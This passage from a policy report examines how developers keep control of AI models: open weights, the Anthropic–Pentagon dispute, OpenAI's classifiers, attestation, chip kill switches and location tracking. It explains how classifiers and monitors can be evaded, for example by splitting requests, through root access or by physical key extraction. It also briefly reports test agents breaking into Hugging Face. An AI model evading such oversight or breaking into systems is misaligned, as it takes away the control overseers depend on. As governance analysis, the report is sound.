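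Independence from vendors may be the strongest argument for downloaded models. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence meant to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them. Large vendors had little reason to build those models, because the language has almost no commercial market, and a vendor that did build them could later have dropped them. Researchers also benefit, because they can examine and alter a downloaded model's weights without asking its developer, and because nobody can quietly make the model worse at their subject, as Anthropic briefly did to AI researchers with Fable 5.

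Of these arguments, only independence requires an unlocked machine, one whose owner can change everything. A locked phone already provides most of the privacy and works without a signal. The owner's full control also makes it impossible to enforce safeguards against them. Rules built into chips might one day restrict what an owner can run, but they would also reduce that independence.

Releasing a small model for download seems worthwhile, because a model that fits on a laptop can help many people and adds little to what a criminal could find elsewhere. The case for release looks weaker for a model that can exploit four out of five recently disclosed software flaws, because the developer cannot withdraw it if it turns out to do more harm than good. Only a few developers make this decision for everyone. SentinelLABS found that three model families, from Meta, Alibaba and Google, held the top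 three places however it counted.

Those developers could at least make better use of the time before they release the weights. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service for about twelve days before publishing the files, and during that time it could still have filtered, logged or withdrawn the model. If developers waited longer and had outside testers try to strip out the refusals and restore the missing skills, honest users would be delayed by a few weeks, but the testers might find a mistake while there was still time to correct it.

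## Military networks, where two developers described opposite degrees of control

A developer can also lose control of a model without publishing its weights, by delivering a copy to a customer whose network the developer cannot access. The main example is classified military networks, which are usually air-gapped, or cut off from the public internet. Staff inspect new software before bringing it in, and data leaves only with permission. Some of these networks have their own clouds, which commercial companies run in separate data centres, so a model can run "in the cloud" while its developer still cannot access it.

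In early 2026, two developers described how much control they had, or would have, over their models at the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). Anthropic told judges that it could not see, change or stop its model once the military had it. OpenAI told the public that it would run its own filters and check for itself that the military kept to agreed limits.

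### How the dispute began

The Department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms had always barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

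Anthropic's chief executive explained why on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that current models are too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. On surveillance, he objected that the law permits too much. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

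Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had given Anthropic until 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Department would either label it a supply-chain risk, which shuts a company out of military contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, Hegseth announced the label and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department.

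### OpenAI's account

OpenAI described its agreement on 28 February and added to the description on 2 March. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI relies on other safeguards besides the contract to enforce them. Its models run only in the cloud, not on edge devices. OpenAI runs the "safety stack" (the protections around the model) and keeps full discretion over it. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers, as providers do in their commercial services.

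OpenAI also published excerpts from the contract. They allow "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected, but set limits. Text added in March prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially purchased data. The Department confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

The excerpts are weaker than the red lines. They forbid the Department to let the model independently direct autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the ban would narrow if the Department relaxed its policy. OpenAI says the contract holds the Department to the laws and policies in force when it signed. But in the published text, only the Department's directive on autonomous weapons has a date, and a general reference to "applicable law" would normally mean the law at the time of use. The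 full contract may settle the point, but it is not public.

OpenAI doesn't explain how it would update a filter inside a classified network or who could refuse the update. If the Department or its cloud contractor has root access to those machines, OpenAI can run its safety stack there only as long as they allow it.

### Anthropic's account

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April, describes a supplier with almost no control after delivery. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Department or a contractor, it has no "back door or remote kill switch" and cannot see how the military uses Claude, operate any classifier or monitor around the model, or send an update. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the government and its cloud companies test before they allow it to replace the old one.

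| | OpenAI, as it described the agreement | Anthropic, as it described Claude Gov in court |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | In the cloud only, for classified work | On classified networks, through other companies' platforms |
| Filters | OpenAI runs and updates classifiers | A monitor gives prompts a risk score but cannot block them, and Anthropic cannot read the scores |
| Company staff | Cleared engineers and researchers take part | Cleared engineers get access only if the Department grants it |
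| Changes after delivery | OpenAI can update its safety stack | None, short of supplying a new model |
| Limits on use | Contract, classifiers and staff | Contract, plus whatever training has built into the model |
| Evidence | A company announcement with excerpts from the contract | Evidence filed in court, which the government did not rebut |

OpenAI gained from presenting its control as strong, because it was answering fears that it had agreed to what Anthropic refused. Anthropic also had a motive, since it needed to convince judges that it had too little control to be dangerous. Its account still deserves more trust, because the government had strong reason to contradict it and enough access to the systems to show if it was false. By August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had listed Anthropic's lack of access among the undisputed facts.

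Nobody has tested OpenAI's account in that way. Amodei reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff, but he runs a competitor that had just lost its place at the Pentagon. OpenAI said that other developers relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. This matches Anthropic's statement to the courts that its usage policy was a contractual limit it had no technical means to enforce.

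### Could Anthropic interfere?

The government's case for the supply-chain label rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that Claude might contain hidden backdoors. He also accused Anthropic of wanting a role in approving military decisions. Michael later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic denied seeking such a role and proposed contract language that gave up any veto over operations.

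Michael's other example was an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to press accounts in the court record, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Questioning the contractor was not interference, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the operation. But a commander might reasonably wonder what a supplier that asks such questions would do if it could switch the model off.

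The Department had used two laws to label Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, concluding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. By then the government had retreated from the claim about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also found that the Department had not behaved as if it feared sabotage. Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and a day after the formal decision, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

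The federal appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other label while the case went on. The court weighed one company's possible losses against having judges manage the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority found that the Department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. "The nub of this dispute was contractual", the majority wrote, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

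Much of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. The law in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. The law in the Washington case is broader, and the majority read it to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. When Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch, the majority answered that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training.

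Both courts' descriptions of Anthropic's control can be correct. Anthropic cannot change the copy the Department already has, but the Department will want a better model within months, and only Anthropic can make the next Claude. That gives Anthropic some influence, though far less than an off switch would. The Department can test the new version, keep the old one or buy from someone else, and Anthropic could not use this influence in the middle of a battle. Testing might miss a behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same concern applies equally to OpenAI's models.

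Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Until a court or the Department removes the label, military contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the Department. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal the California ruling.

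### Do autonomous weapons need a model on board?

OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons "would require edge deployment". This is partly right, because a drone that has to recognise a target and react within a second while the enemy jams its radio cannot wait for an answer from a distant data centre.

But an autonomous weapon, as Amodei defines it, selects a target and attacks it without a person, and these two steps can happen on different machines. Suppose an air force is hunting mobile missile launchers. A model in a classified cloud studies satellite images, picks out twelve vehicles and returns their coordinates. Ordinary software sends the coordinates to twelve drones, which need only simple guidance to fly there and explode. Unless an officer examines each image first, no person is making the decision, even though the AI model never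 left the data centre. An officer who has only five seconds per vehicle adds little human control.

A weapon does not always need to run its AI model on board. Crews already fly armed drones by satellite from other continents, and a model in the cloud could in principle use the same link when nobody is jamming it.

The military already uses hosted models for the earlier steps. Amodei listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's existing uses. Keeping OpenAI's models off edge devices therefore rules out one type of autonomous weapon, but not a system in which a cloud-hosted model chooses the target and a simpler machine attacks it. The Department's procedures determine whether a person checks that choice. OpenAI's classifier could check the request for coordinates, but the request would look the same whether or not an officer reviewed the target. OpenAI's cleared engineers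 might know whether one did, if the Department shows them the rest of the system.

### Can a classifier recognise unlawful surveillance?

A classifier could flag some requests from their wording alone, such as an analyst asking for the names and home addresses of everyone who attended a protest in Chicago.

Most surveillance would involve more routine requests. An analyst might upload two tables and ask the model to match them by phone number, then list where each phone spent the night. The phones could belong to a foreign militia or to American journalists. Whether the work is lawful depends on whose phones they are, how the Department got the data, and the analyst's legal authority and purpose. The tables may contain none of this information. Someone who wanted to hide whose phones they are could replace names with numbers and remove the country codes.

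The contract makes the classifier's task even harder because the added language prohibits surveillance that is "intentional" or "deliberate". An analyst who accidentally collects Americans' records while tracking a foreign target may not be violating the contract, so a classifier would have to infer the analyst's intention from a request to merge two tables.

Amodei's worry about harmless scraps of data also applies to the filter. The individual steps may not reveal that the finished product is a file on every resident of a city, just as a cyberattack can be split into innocent-looking requests. A cleared researcher might find out by asking the analyst what the project is for. OpenAI says it is "confident" that mass surveillance cannot happen, but its announcement doesn't give enough evidence to support this, since it includes no figures on how often its classifiers miss such work or flag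 legitimate analysis.

The exclusion of the intelligence agencies is easier to enforce, since OpenAI or the cloud operator can refuse to open an account for the NSA. But that would not stop another part of the Department from analysing data the NSA had collected.

### If the Department objects to a block

Suppose OpenAI's classifier blocks the request to match phone numbers, and the Department insists that the work is lawful. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, but its contract with the Department allows all lawful purposes. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. It does not describe what happens if the two sides disagree about whether either side has broken them.

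OpenAI could loosen the classifier without anyone outside knowing, or it could refuse and face the threats that Anthropic faced. The September ruling makes those threats more serious. Under the majority's reading, the test is whether a supplier might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. A company that runs a live filter and can change it at will seems to fit that description better than Anthropic, which had nothing to switch off. The Department would still have to show that the label was necessary and that no milder measure would do, but the majority did not demand much on the second point, accepting that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over examining every use of Claude separately.

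In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's presumed replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. OpenAI has opposed the label for Anthropic and asked the Department to offer all developers the same terms. For now, OpenAI's technical control depends on the Department, which can punish the company for exercising it.

### The customer's case against a supplier's veto

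A military has good reasons to reject a supplier that can stop a system in use. If a unit under fire relies on a model to sort incoming drone reports, a refusal at the wrong moment could kill people, even if nobody intended it. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this, and nothing in the record suggests bad faith. Soldiers often can't wait for a repair, although an agency studying disease usually can.

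Remote control also creates a security risk. If OpenAI can change a filter inside a classified network, an enemy who breaks into OpenAI might be able to change it too, or get into the network by the same route, which is the kind of route an air gap is meant to close.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The accusation was unfair, because Anthropic had no such power and had offered to disclaim it. But the principle behind it is sound. A software company should not have that power, because voters cannot remove its executives the way they can remove a government that fights badly.

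These arguments are strong against a live switch but much weaker against limits agreed in advance. Commanders can plan around a known limit, as they do with a missile's range. If the Department dislikes the limit, it can buy another product, a right that neither Anthropic nor Judge Lin disputed. There is also a case for some outside check, because voters and courts can respond only to abuses they hear about, and classified surveillance may stay hidden for decades. A supplier's filter could be one of the few safeguards that the people running the programme do not control.

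One compromise would be to record suspicious uses without blocking them. Claude Gov already gives prompts a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see. An inspector general or congressional committee with access to those scores and the prompts could investigate possible abuse without interrupting an operation. This would suit surveillance better than weapons, because investigators can order an unlawful database deleted after the fact but cannot reverse a mistaken killing.

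## Using chips to enforce rules on machines someone else owns

Whoever has root can remove a developer's filter, on a classified network as on a desktop computer. Some chips now on sale partly solve this problem. They hold secrets that even root cannot read, which lets a company check remotely what software a machine is running before trusting it with something valuable, such as a model. Researchers have also proposed chips that would stop working unless someone kept renewing their permission to run, and Congress is considering a law to track where exported chips are.

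### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation is a signed statement from a chip that tells a distant party which software a machine is running. Suppose a bank wants to run a developer's closed model on its own servers, and the developer agrees on condition that its classifier checks every request. The developer puts the classifier and the model server into one software package. It sends the bank this package and an encrypted copy of the weights, but keeps the decryption key. The bank's machine obtains the key in five steps:

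1. **A key in the chip.** During manufacture, the chip maker gives each chip a private key that no software can read out, and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. **Measurement.** As a protected virtual machine starts on the bank's server, the hardware and firmware compute a fingerprint of the software they load. Changing one character of the classifier would change the fingerprint.
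3. **A signed report.** The developer's server sends a long random number. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprint, that number and a public key that the virtual machine has just created. The random number keeps the bank from reusing an old report.
4. **The check.** The developer's server confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip with up-to-date firmware, and that the fingerprint matches the approved package.
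5. **Release.** The server encrypts the weights' key so that only this virtual machine can open it. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights and starts the model.

On an AI server, the main processor and the graphics chips (GPUs) each need their identity verified. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes NVIDIA's H100 as having the main features this requires: keys fused into the chip, a startup process that accepts only signed firmware, and attestation reports.

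If the bank's administrator deletes the classifier and restarts the machine, the fingerprint no longer matches and the developer's server withholds the key. Editing the classifier while it runs should also fail, because the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory. A developer could in principle require the same proof that NVIDIA's Sentry monitor was running, so that an owner who left it out would not get the key.

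A report identifies the software but doesn't show whether it is secure. If the model server has a maintenance mode that skips the classifier, the bank can use it and the report will show nothing wrong. In terms of Anderson's reference monitor, the chip helps make the classifier tamper-proof, but the developer still has to ensure that every request goes through it. The package also contains an operating system and GPU drivers, which are far too large to analyse completely.

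The developer may later discover a flaw in its classifier. It can remove the old package from the approved list, but a machine that already has the key will keep working until it needs a new one. A key that expires daily would force the bank to install the new version within a day. The developer would then have much of the control that Anthropic had over Claude Fable 5, on hardware it doesn't own. It would still know less than Anthropic, because it couldn't compare requests across customers unless the package sent logs back. The bank may have wanted its own servers to avoid sending those logs.

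Google sells a commercial product close to this arrangement, a version of Gemini that runs in customers' own data centres, including ones with no internet connection, on NVIDIA servers that encrypt data in use. The companies presented it as protecting both the customer's prompts and Google's model. Their aim was secrecy rather than preventing misuse, but the same protections would also cover a classifier running inside the protected machine. This approach doesn't help with a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, because anyone can already download its weights unencrypted.

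### Confidential computing protects both sides

The encrypted memory in the bank's server is an example of confidential computing, in which hardware hides a running program's data from the operating system, the hypervisor and the machine's owner. Intel and AMD sell processors that do this for whole virtual machines. NVIDIA extended it to GPUs with the H100, which encrypts data travelling between it and the processor.

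Ansari reports that current GPUs cannot protect a job spread over several chips, which would leave the largest models unprotected. That claim comes from an older paper and seems out of date, since NVIDIA advertises protected links between GPUs in its newer Blackwell generation.

The hardware protects whoever chose the software and holds the keys from whoever runs the machine. In the bank's case, it protects the developer's classifier from the bank. When a customer rents a confidential virtual machine from a cloud company, the customer chooses the software, and the hardware protects it from the cloud company.

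When a chip stops the cloud company from reading a rented server's memory, a hospital can analyse patients' records there without trusting the company's staff. A criminal who runs a downloaded model with its refusals trained away gets the same protection. The cloud company still knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, and it can switch the machine off. But it can't read the memory to find out which model is running or what it is writing, so it has less evidence for checking another company's complaint about an attack from that server.

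In theory, attestation could restore some of this visibility. The cloud company could require each customer to prove that an approved monitor was running inside the encrypted machine. But the company would also need to know that the monitor could observe everything the customer's software did, which is much harder to verify than the monitor's fingerprint. Ansari cites Heim and colleagues, who judged that detailed checks of this kind were "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", although the technology was getting closer.

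Apple uses attestation to restrict what its own servers can do with users' requests. Its Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple records the fingerprint of every software release for these servers in a public log and publishes the software for outside researchers to inspect. Before sending a request, the phone checks a server's attestation and encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged release can read it. The software gives Apple's staff no way to log in, and it deletes the request after answering.

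Here the user's phone does the checking, and Apple is the operator being restricted. This is good for privacy, but Apple gives up some of the usual advantages of running a model in the cloud. It can still filter each request and limit how many a device sends, but it can't store prompts and look for patterns, as Anthropic does with its 30 days of logs. Users also have to trust Apple's chips, because Apple designs the hardware that attests to Apple's software.

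### Chips that need a licence to run

Attestation lets a developer withhold its model from a machine that fails the check, but the machine's owner can still run a different model because the chip keeps working. To prevent that, someone would have to control the chip itself.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block performs a small task essential to the chip, such as adding numbers or routing data, but only while authorized. The block tracks a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation.

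To top up the allowance, a block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and returns the signed number as a licence. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuits and raises the allowance if the signature is valid. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops and the chip's calculations go wrong. Petrie chose a permission that runs out because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a hidden, shielded room.

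Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of a chip like the H100. Ansari thinks the transistor count is too low, because the blocks would need extra circuitry to withstand physical attacks. But even blocks five times as large would take up only about 2.5% of the chip. Nobody has built one of these blocks yet, which is a bigger problem than their size.

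Other designs put the control in fewer places. In a scheme called offline licensing, the GPU's firmware would cut performance to 1% when a licence expired. Intel has sold a similar commercial service that unlocks extra processor features for a fee. Another design seals a second processor in an enclosure with the AI chip to monitor everything going in and out. This processor could enforce more detailed rules, such as a cap on the computation used to train a model, and would erase its secrets if someone broke the seal. A single control point is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker has to defeat only one thing, and nobody has published how much the constant checking would reduce speed.

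Licences mainly suit slow decisions about who may use large amounts of computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes them in a proposed "pause button" for training dangerously powerful models. Licences would do little about a runaway agent, because it could do harm before they expired. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't halt every chip, but OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face over a weekend.

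A licence also permits the chip to run whether or not safeguards such as a classifier are in place. An authoriser could demand an attestation report before each renewal and refuse to renew unless the report showed that the owner was running approved software. This would be the strongest proposed form of enforcement against an owner, because it would apply to downloaded models too. It would also let the authoriser decide what software everyone else may run.

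### What exists now

| Technique | Status in December 2026 | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation and confidential computing | On sale in server processors and AI chips | Whether a machine receives a secret, such as the key to a model |
| Private Cloud Compute | In use for Apple Intelligence | What Apple can learn from users' requests |
| NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence | Running on more than 100,000 GPUs | Nothing directly; it estimates where chips are |
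| Licences checked by firmware | Proposed, with a commercial precedent at Intel | How fast a chip runs |
| Embedded off-switches | A design on paper | Whether a chip runs |
| Joint approval by several governments | A concept with no prototype | Whether a large training run starts |

Ansari sorted 20 hardware-related mechanisms by readiness, using published research rather than new tests. The enforcement tools Ansari rates as usable today are administrative: export controls, reporting rules, and cloud companies refusing customers. Hardware off-switches still need research and development. Ansari gives attestation two ratings because it exists commercially, but not in a form that could withstand a hostile government.

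### Tracking where chips are

The proposal closest to becoming law would require chips to have some means of location verification before they are exported. It is aimed at smugglers, who get around US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China by shipping them through other countries. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that the bill, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in the House on 15 May 2025.

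GPS signals do not reach inside data centres and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes locating a chip by timing its reply to a message instead. A trusted server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server.

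For example, if a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply within three milliseconds of sending a request, the chip must be less than 450 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 16 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply doesn't show that a chip is far away, because a congested network can also cause delays. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be, but a failed check only gives inspectors a reason to visit. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, citing the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

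In *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, CSET judged timed checks backed by physical inspections the most feasible approach. It expected them to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warned that their shortcomings had received too little attention. CSET also wants a certified third party to run the system, because a chip maker would have a conflict of interest in reporting on its own customers.

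The Chip Security Act has become more flexible since 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered exports, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that periodic audits need not be unannounced. A data centre that knows when an audit is coming can move its smuggled chips beforehand.

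Congress has not passed the Chip Security Act, but it may do so soon as part of the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quoted a Politico report of 3 December that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported including a package of chip measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the Act was one of three bills in the package, and that Scott's approval was the last it needed from congressional leaders. The final text could still differ from the March version.

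NVIDIA has announced a similar requirement for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November the company said it would make its free Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for them. NVIDIA gave no start date. The tool uses server data and communication delays to estimate whether chips are in authorised places, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

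Even perfect tracking of a chip's location would not enforce any AI safeguard. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes verifying where a chip is from verifying who uses it and what for. A customer in another country can still use a chip in the correct building in Malaysia to run a model that refuses no requests.

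### When the owner has a screwdriver

Most confidential computing assumes that an attacker works through software, but a machine's owner also has physical access to the hardware. According to a RAND study that Ansari quotes, the security features of NVIDIA's chips "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

In October 2025, academic researchers showed how serious this gap is. Their attack, TEE.fail, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from up-to-date servers to which they had physical access. With those keys, they could make an unprotected AI workload pass as a protected one. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop physical attacks of this sort. But a developer who ships a model to a customer's building is relying on the chip where the customer can physically attack it.

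Breaking the lock on a model also does wider damage than breaking the lock on a chip. If one customer extracts the weights from one server, it can publish them, which makes the developer's lock on every other server pointless. With Petrie's off-switch, an attacker who unlocks one chip gains only that chip and has to defeat thousands of blocks again to unlock the next. Ansari similarly argues that governments have laboratories that can take a chip apart, but that doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical.

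Attestation should work reasonably well when a developer also chooses its customers carefully. A bank, for example, probably won't attack its own servers, because it would risk its reputation and its contract. Attestation would stop a careless administrator, a dishonest employee or an intruder working remotely. Relying on it when selling a dangerous model to strangers would be reckless.

Everyone in these schemes also has to trust the chip maker. Someone who stole its signing key, or a government that forced the company to misuse it, could make a fake machine look genuine. Ansari thinks governments pose a more serious threat by tampering with chips during design or manufacture than by attacking finished chips, because one hidden change could affect a whole production run. Unintentional flaws are also a risk, and researchers have broken SGX, an earlier Intel system for protecting programs,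 several times.

### Old chips and offline machines

No software update can add security blocks to a chip that NVIDIA has already sold. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in controls over computation, and another four years to spread them widely enough. If work began now, the controls would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, anyone who wanted to avoid them could use older chips. China might also be making competitive chips without the controls by that time.

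Licences can work on offline machines because the owner can carry the random numbers out of a closed network on a storage device and bring the signed licences back in. Attestation can also work offline if the developer puts its key server inside the network, but the developer then cannot quickly withdraw approval from a faulty package. Timed location checks don't work offline, which is one reason the Chip Security Act allows audits instead. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, presents those audits as the option for air-gapped data centres.

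### Who holds the switch

A system that can stop chips can also stop the wrong ones, which Perez calls wrongful activation. Perez compares this to the red button beside an escalator. Anyone can press it without cause, and the sudden halt can injure riders. A chip switch could stop the chips that hospitals and power companies use, along with those of its intended target. When the US government ordered foreign nationals cut off from Fable 5, they lost one model and could use others. If the government had been able to withhold chip licences, they could have lost every model running on those chips, including ones they had downloaded to be independent.

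The authoriser's keys would be an obvious target. Petrie warns that a thief who copied them could defeat the system by issuing unlimited licences, and that an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in widely separated places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign together. Requiring several governments to sign would also make it harder for one of them to abuse the switch, but any one of them might then be able to halt everyone's chips by refusing. Countries that import their chips would have good reason to reject any arrangement that left the decision to the US government.

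In an August 2025 post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.", NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. NVIDIA also had a commercial motive to oppose such switches, because Chinese regulators had just summoned it over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip.

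The argument is stronger against off-switches than against location checks. Petrie's blocks would create a new way for every chip to fail at once, although they would not be spyware, because they would hold no secret to steal and could not read the owner's data. A location check only reports where a chip is, and NVIDIA appears to accept that it can be done. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act. In technical discussions, Foster said, NVIDIA's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this", while NVIDIA's industry group was calling the requirement "potentially infeasible".

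Critics can reasonably worry that chip tracking will lead to mandatory off switches. Before the bill existed, Foster told Reuters that it should also keep unlicensed chips from starting up. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggested that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips found in forbidden places. The Chip Security Act, as the House committee passed it, calls for proof that a chip has not been diverted. Congress would need to go considerably further to require chips that turn themselves off.

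The bank's arrangement with its developer avoids most of these objections. The bank agrees to the lock in exchange for a model it could not otherwise have. If the developer withdraws the key, the bank loses that model but can run any other on the same chips.

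## What a cloud provider can see and do

A cloud company can stop a customer without special chips, because it owns the machines and can shut off any of them within minutes. Knowing which customers to stop is harder. Cloud companies promise not to read what their customers store and run, and few banks or hospitals would rent from one that read this data. The companies still learn a good deal about their customers from running the machines and sending the bills.

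### Identity, chips and power

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, read the privacy policies of large and small providers and held six interviews with commercial ones. They found that providers usually have:

- The customer's name, billing address, card details and IP addresses, though a customer can fake much of this.
- The type and number of chips the customer rented, and for how long. This is very hard to fake, since the provider hands out the chips.
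- Power use and the traffic between machines, and at some providers how busy each chip is. A customer can disguise these by changing how a program runs, probably at some cost in speed.
- The volume of data entering and leaving, and where it goes.

The customer's code and data are off limits by design.

The number of chips a customer rents, and for how long, limits how much computation the customer can use for training. An NVIDIA H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so a customer who rents 10,000 of them for 30 days can perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Heim and colleagues assume that large training runs use about 34% of a chip's capacity, so the total is probably nearer 9 × 10²⁴. A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The provider could have told from its invoices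 that this rental was too small to reach that threshold.

A cloud provider cannot rule out that a customer has rented more computing power elsewhere. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes a model trained over the internet on machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes, which leaves little traffic for any one provider to notice. Providers would have to compare records to find a run split among them.

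### The view from each type of service

A provider sees more when it runs more of the system. With bare-metal rental, the customer gets a whole physical server. With managed containers, the customer supplies programs and the provider runs the servers underneath. With a hosted model endpoint, the customer sends prompts to an address.

| Service | What the provider runs | What it can normally see | What stays hidden |
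|---|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | Building, power, network and server hardware | Customer, chips, hours, power use, traffic volumes and addresses | Which programs run |
| Virtual machine | The same, plus the hypervisor | Also the processor, disk and network use of each virtual machine | Programs inside, and often GPU activity, because the customer's system controls the GPU |
| Managed containers | The same, plus the host's operating system | Also each container's name, start and stop times, memory use and GPU activity | What the programs are for |
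| Hosted model endpoint | Everything, including the model server | Also the model, the number and length of requests, and any classifier's verdicts | What the customer does with the answers |

A cloud provider's hypervisor administrator can normally read a virtual machine's memory, so much of what the provider doesn't see stays hidden because of a contract. A provider that also offers hosted endpoints may know a lot about a customer's chatbot but almost nothing about the servers that customer rents.

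### Training or inference?

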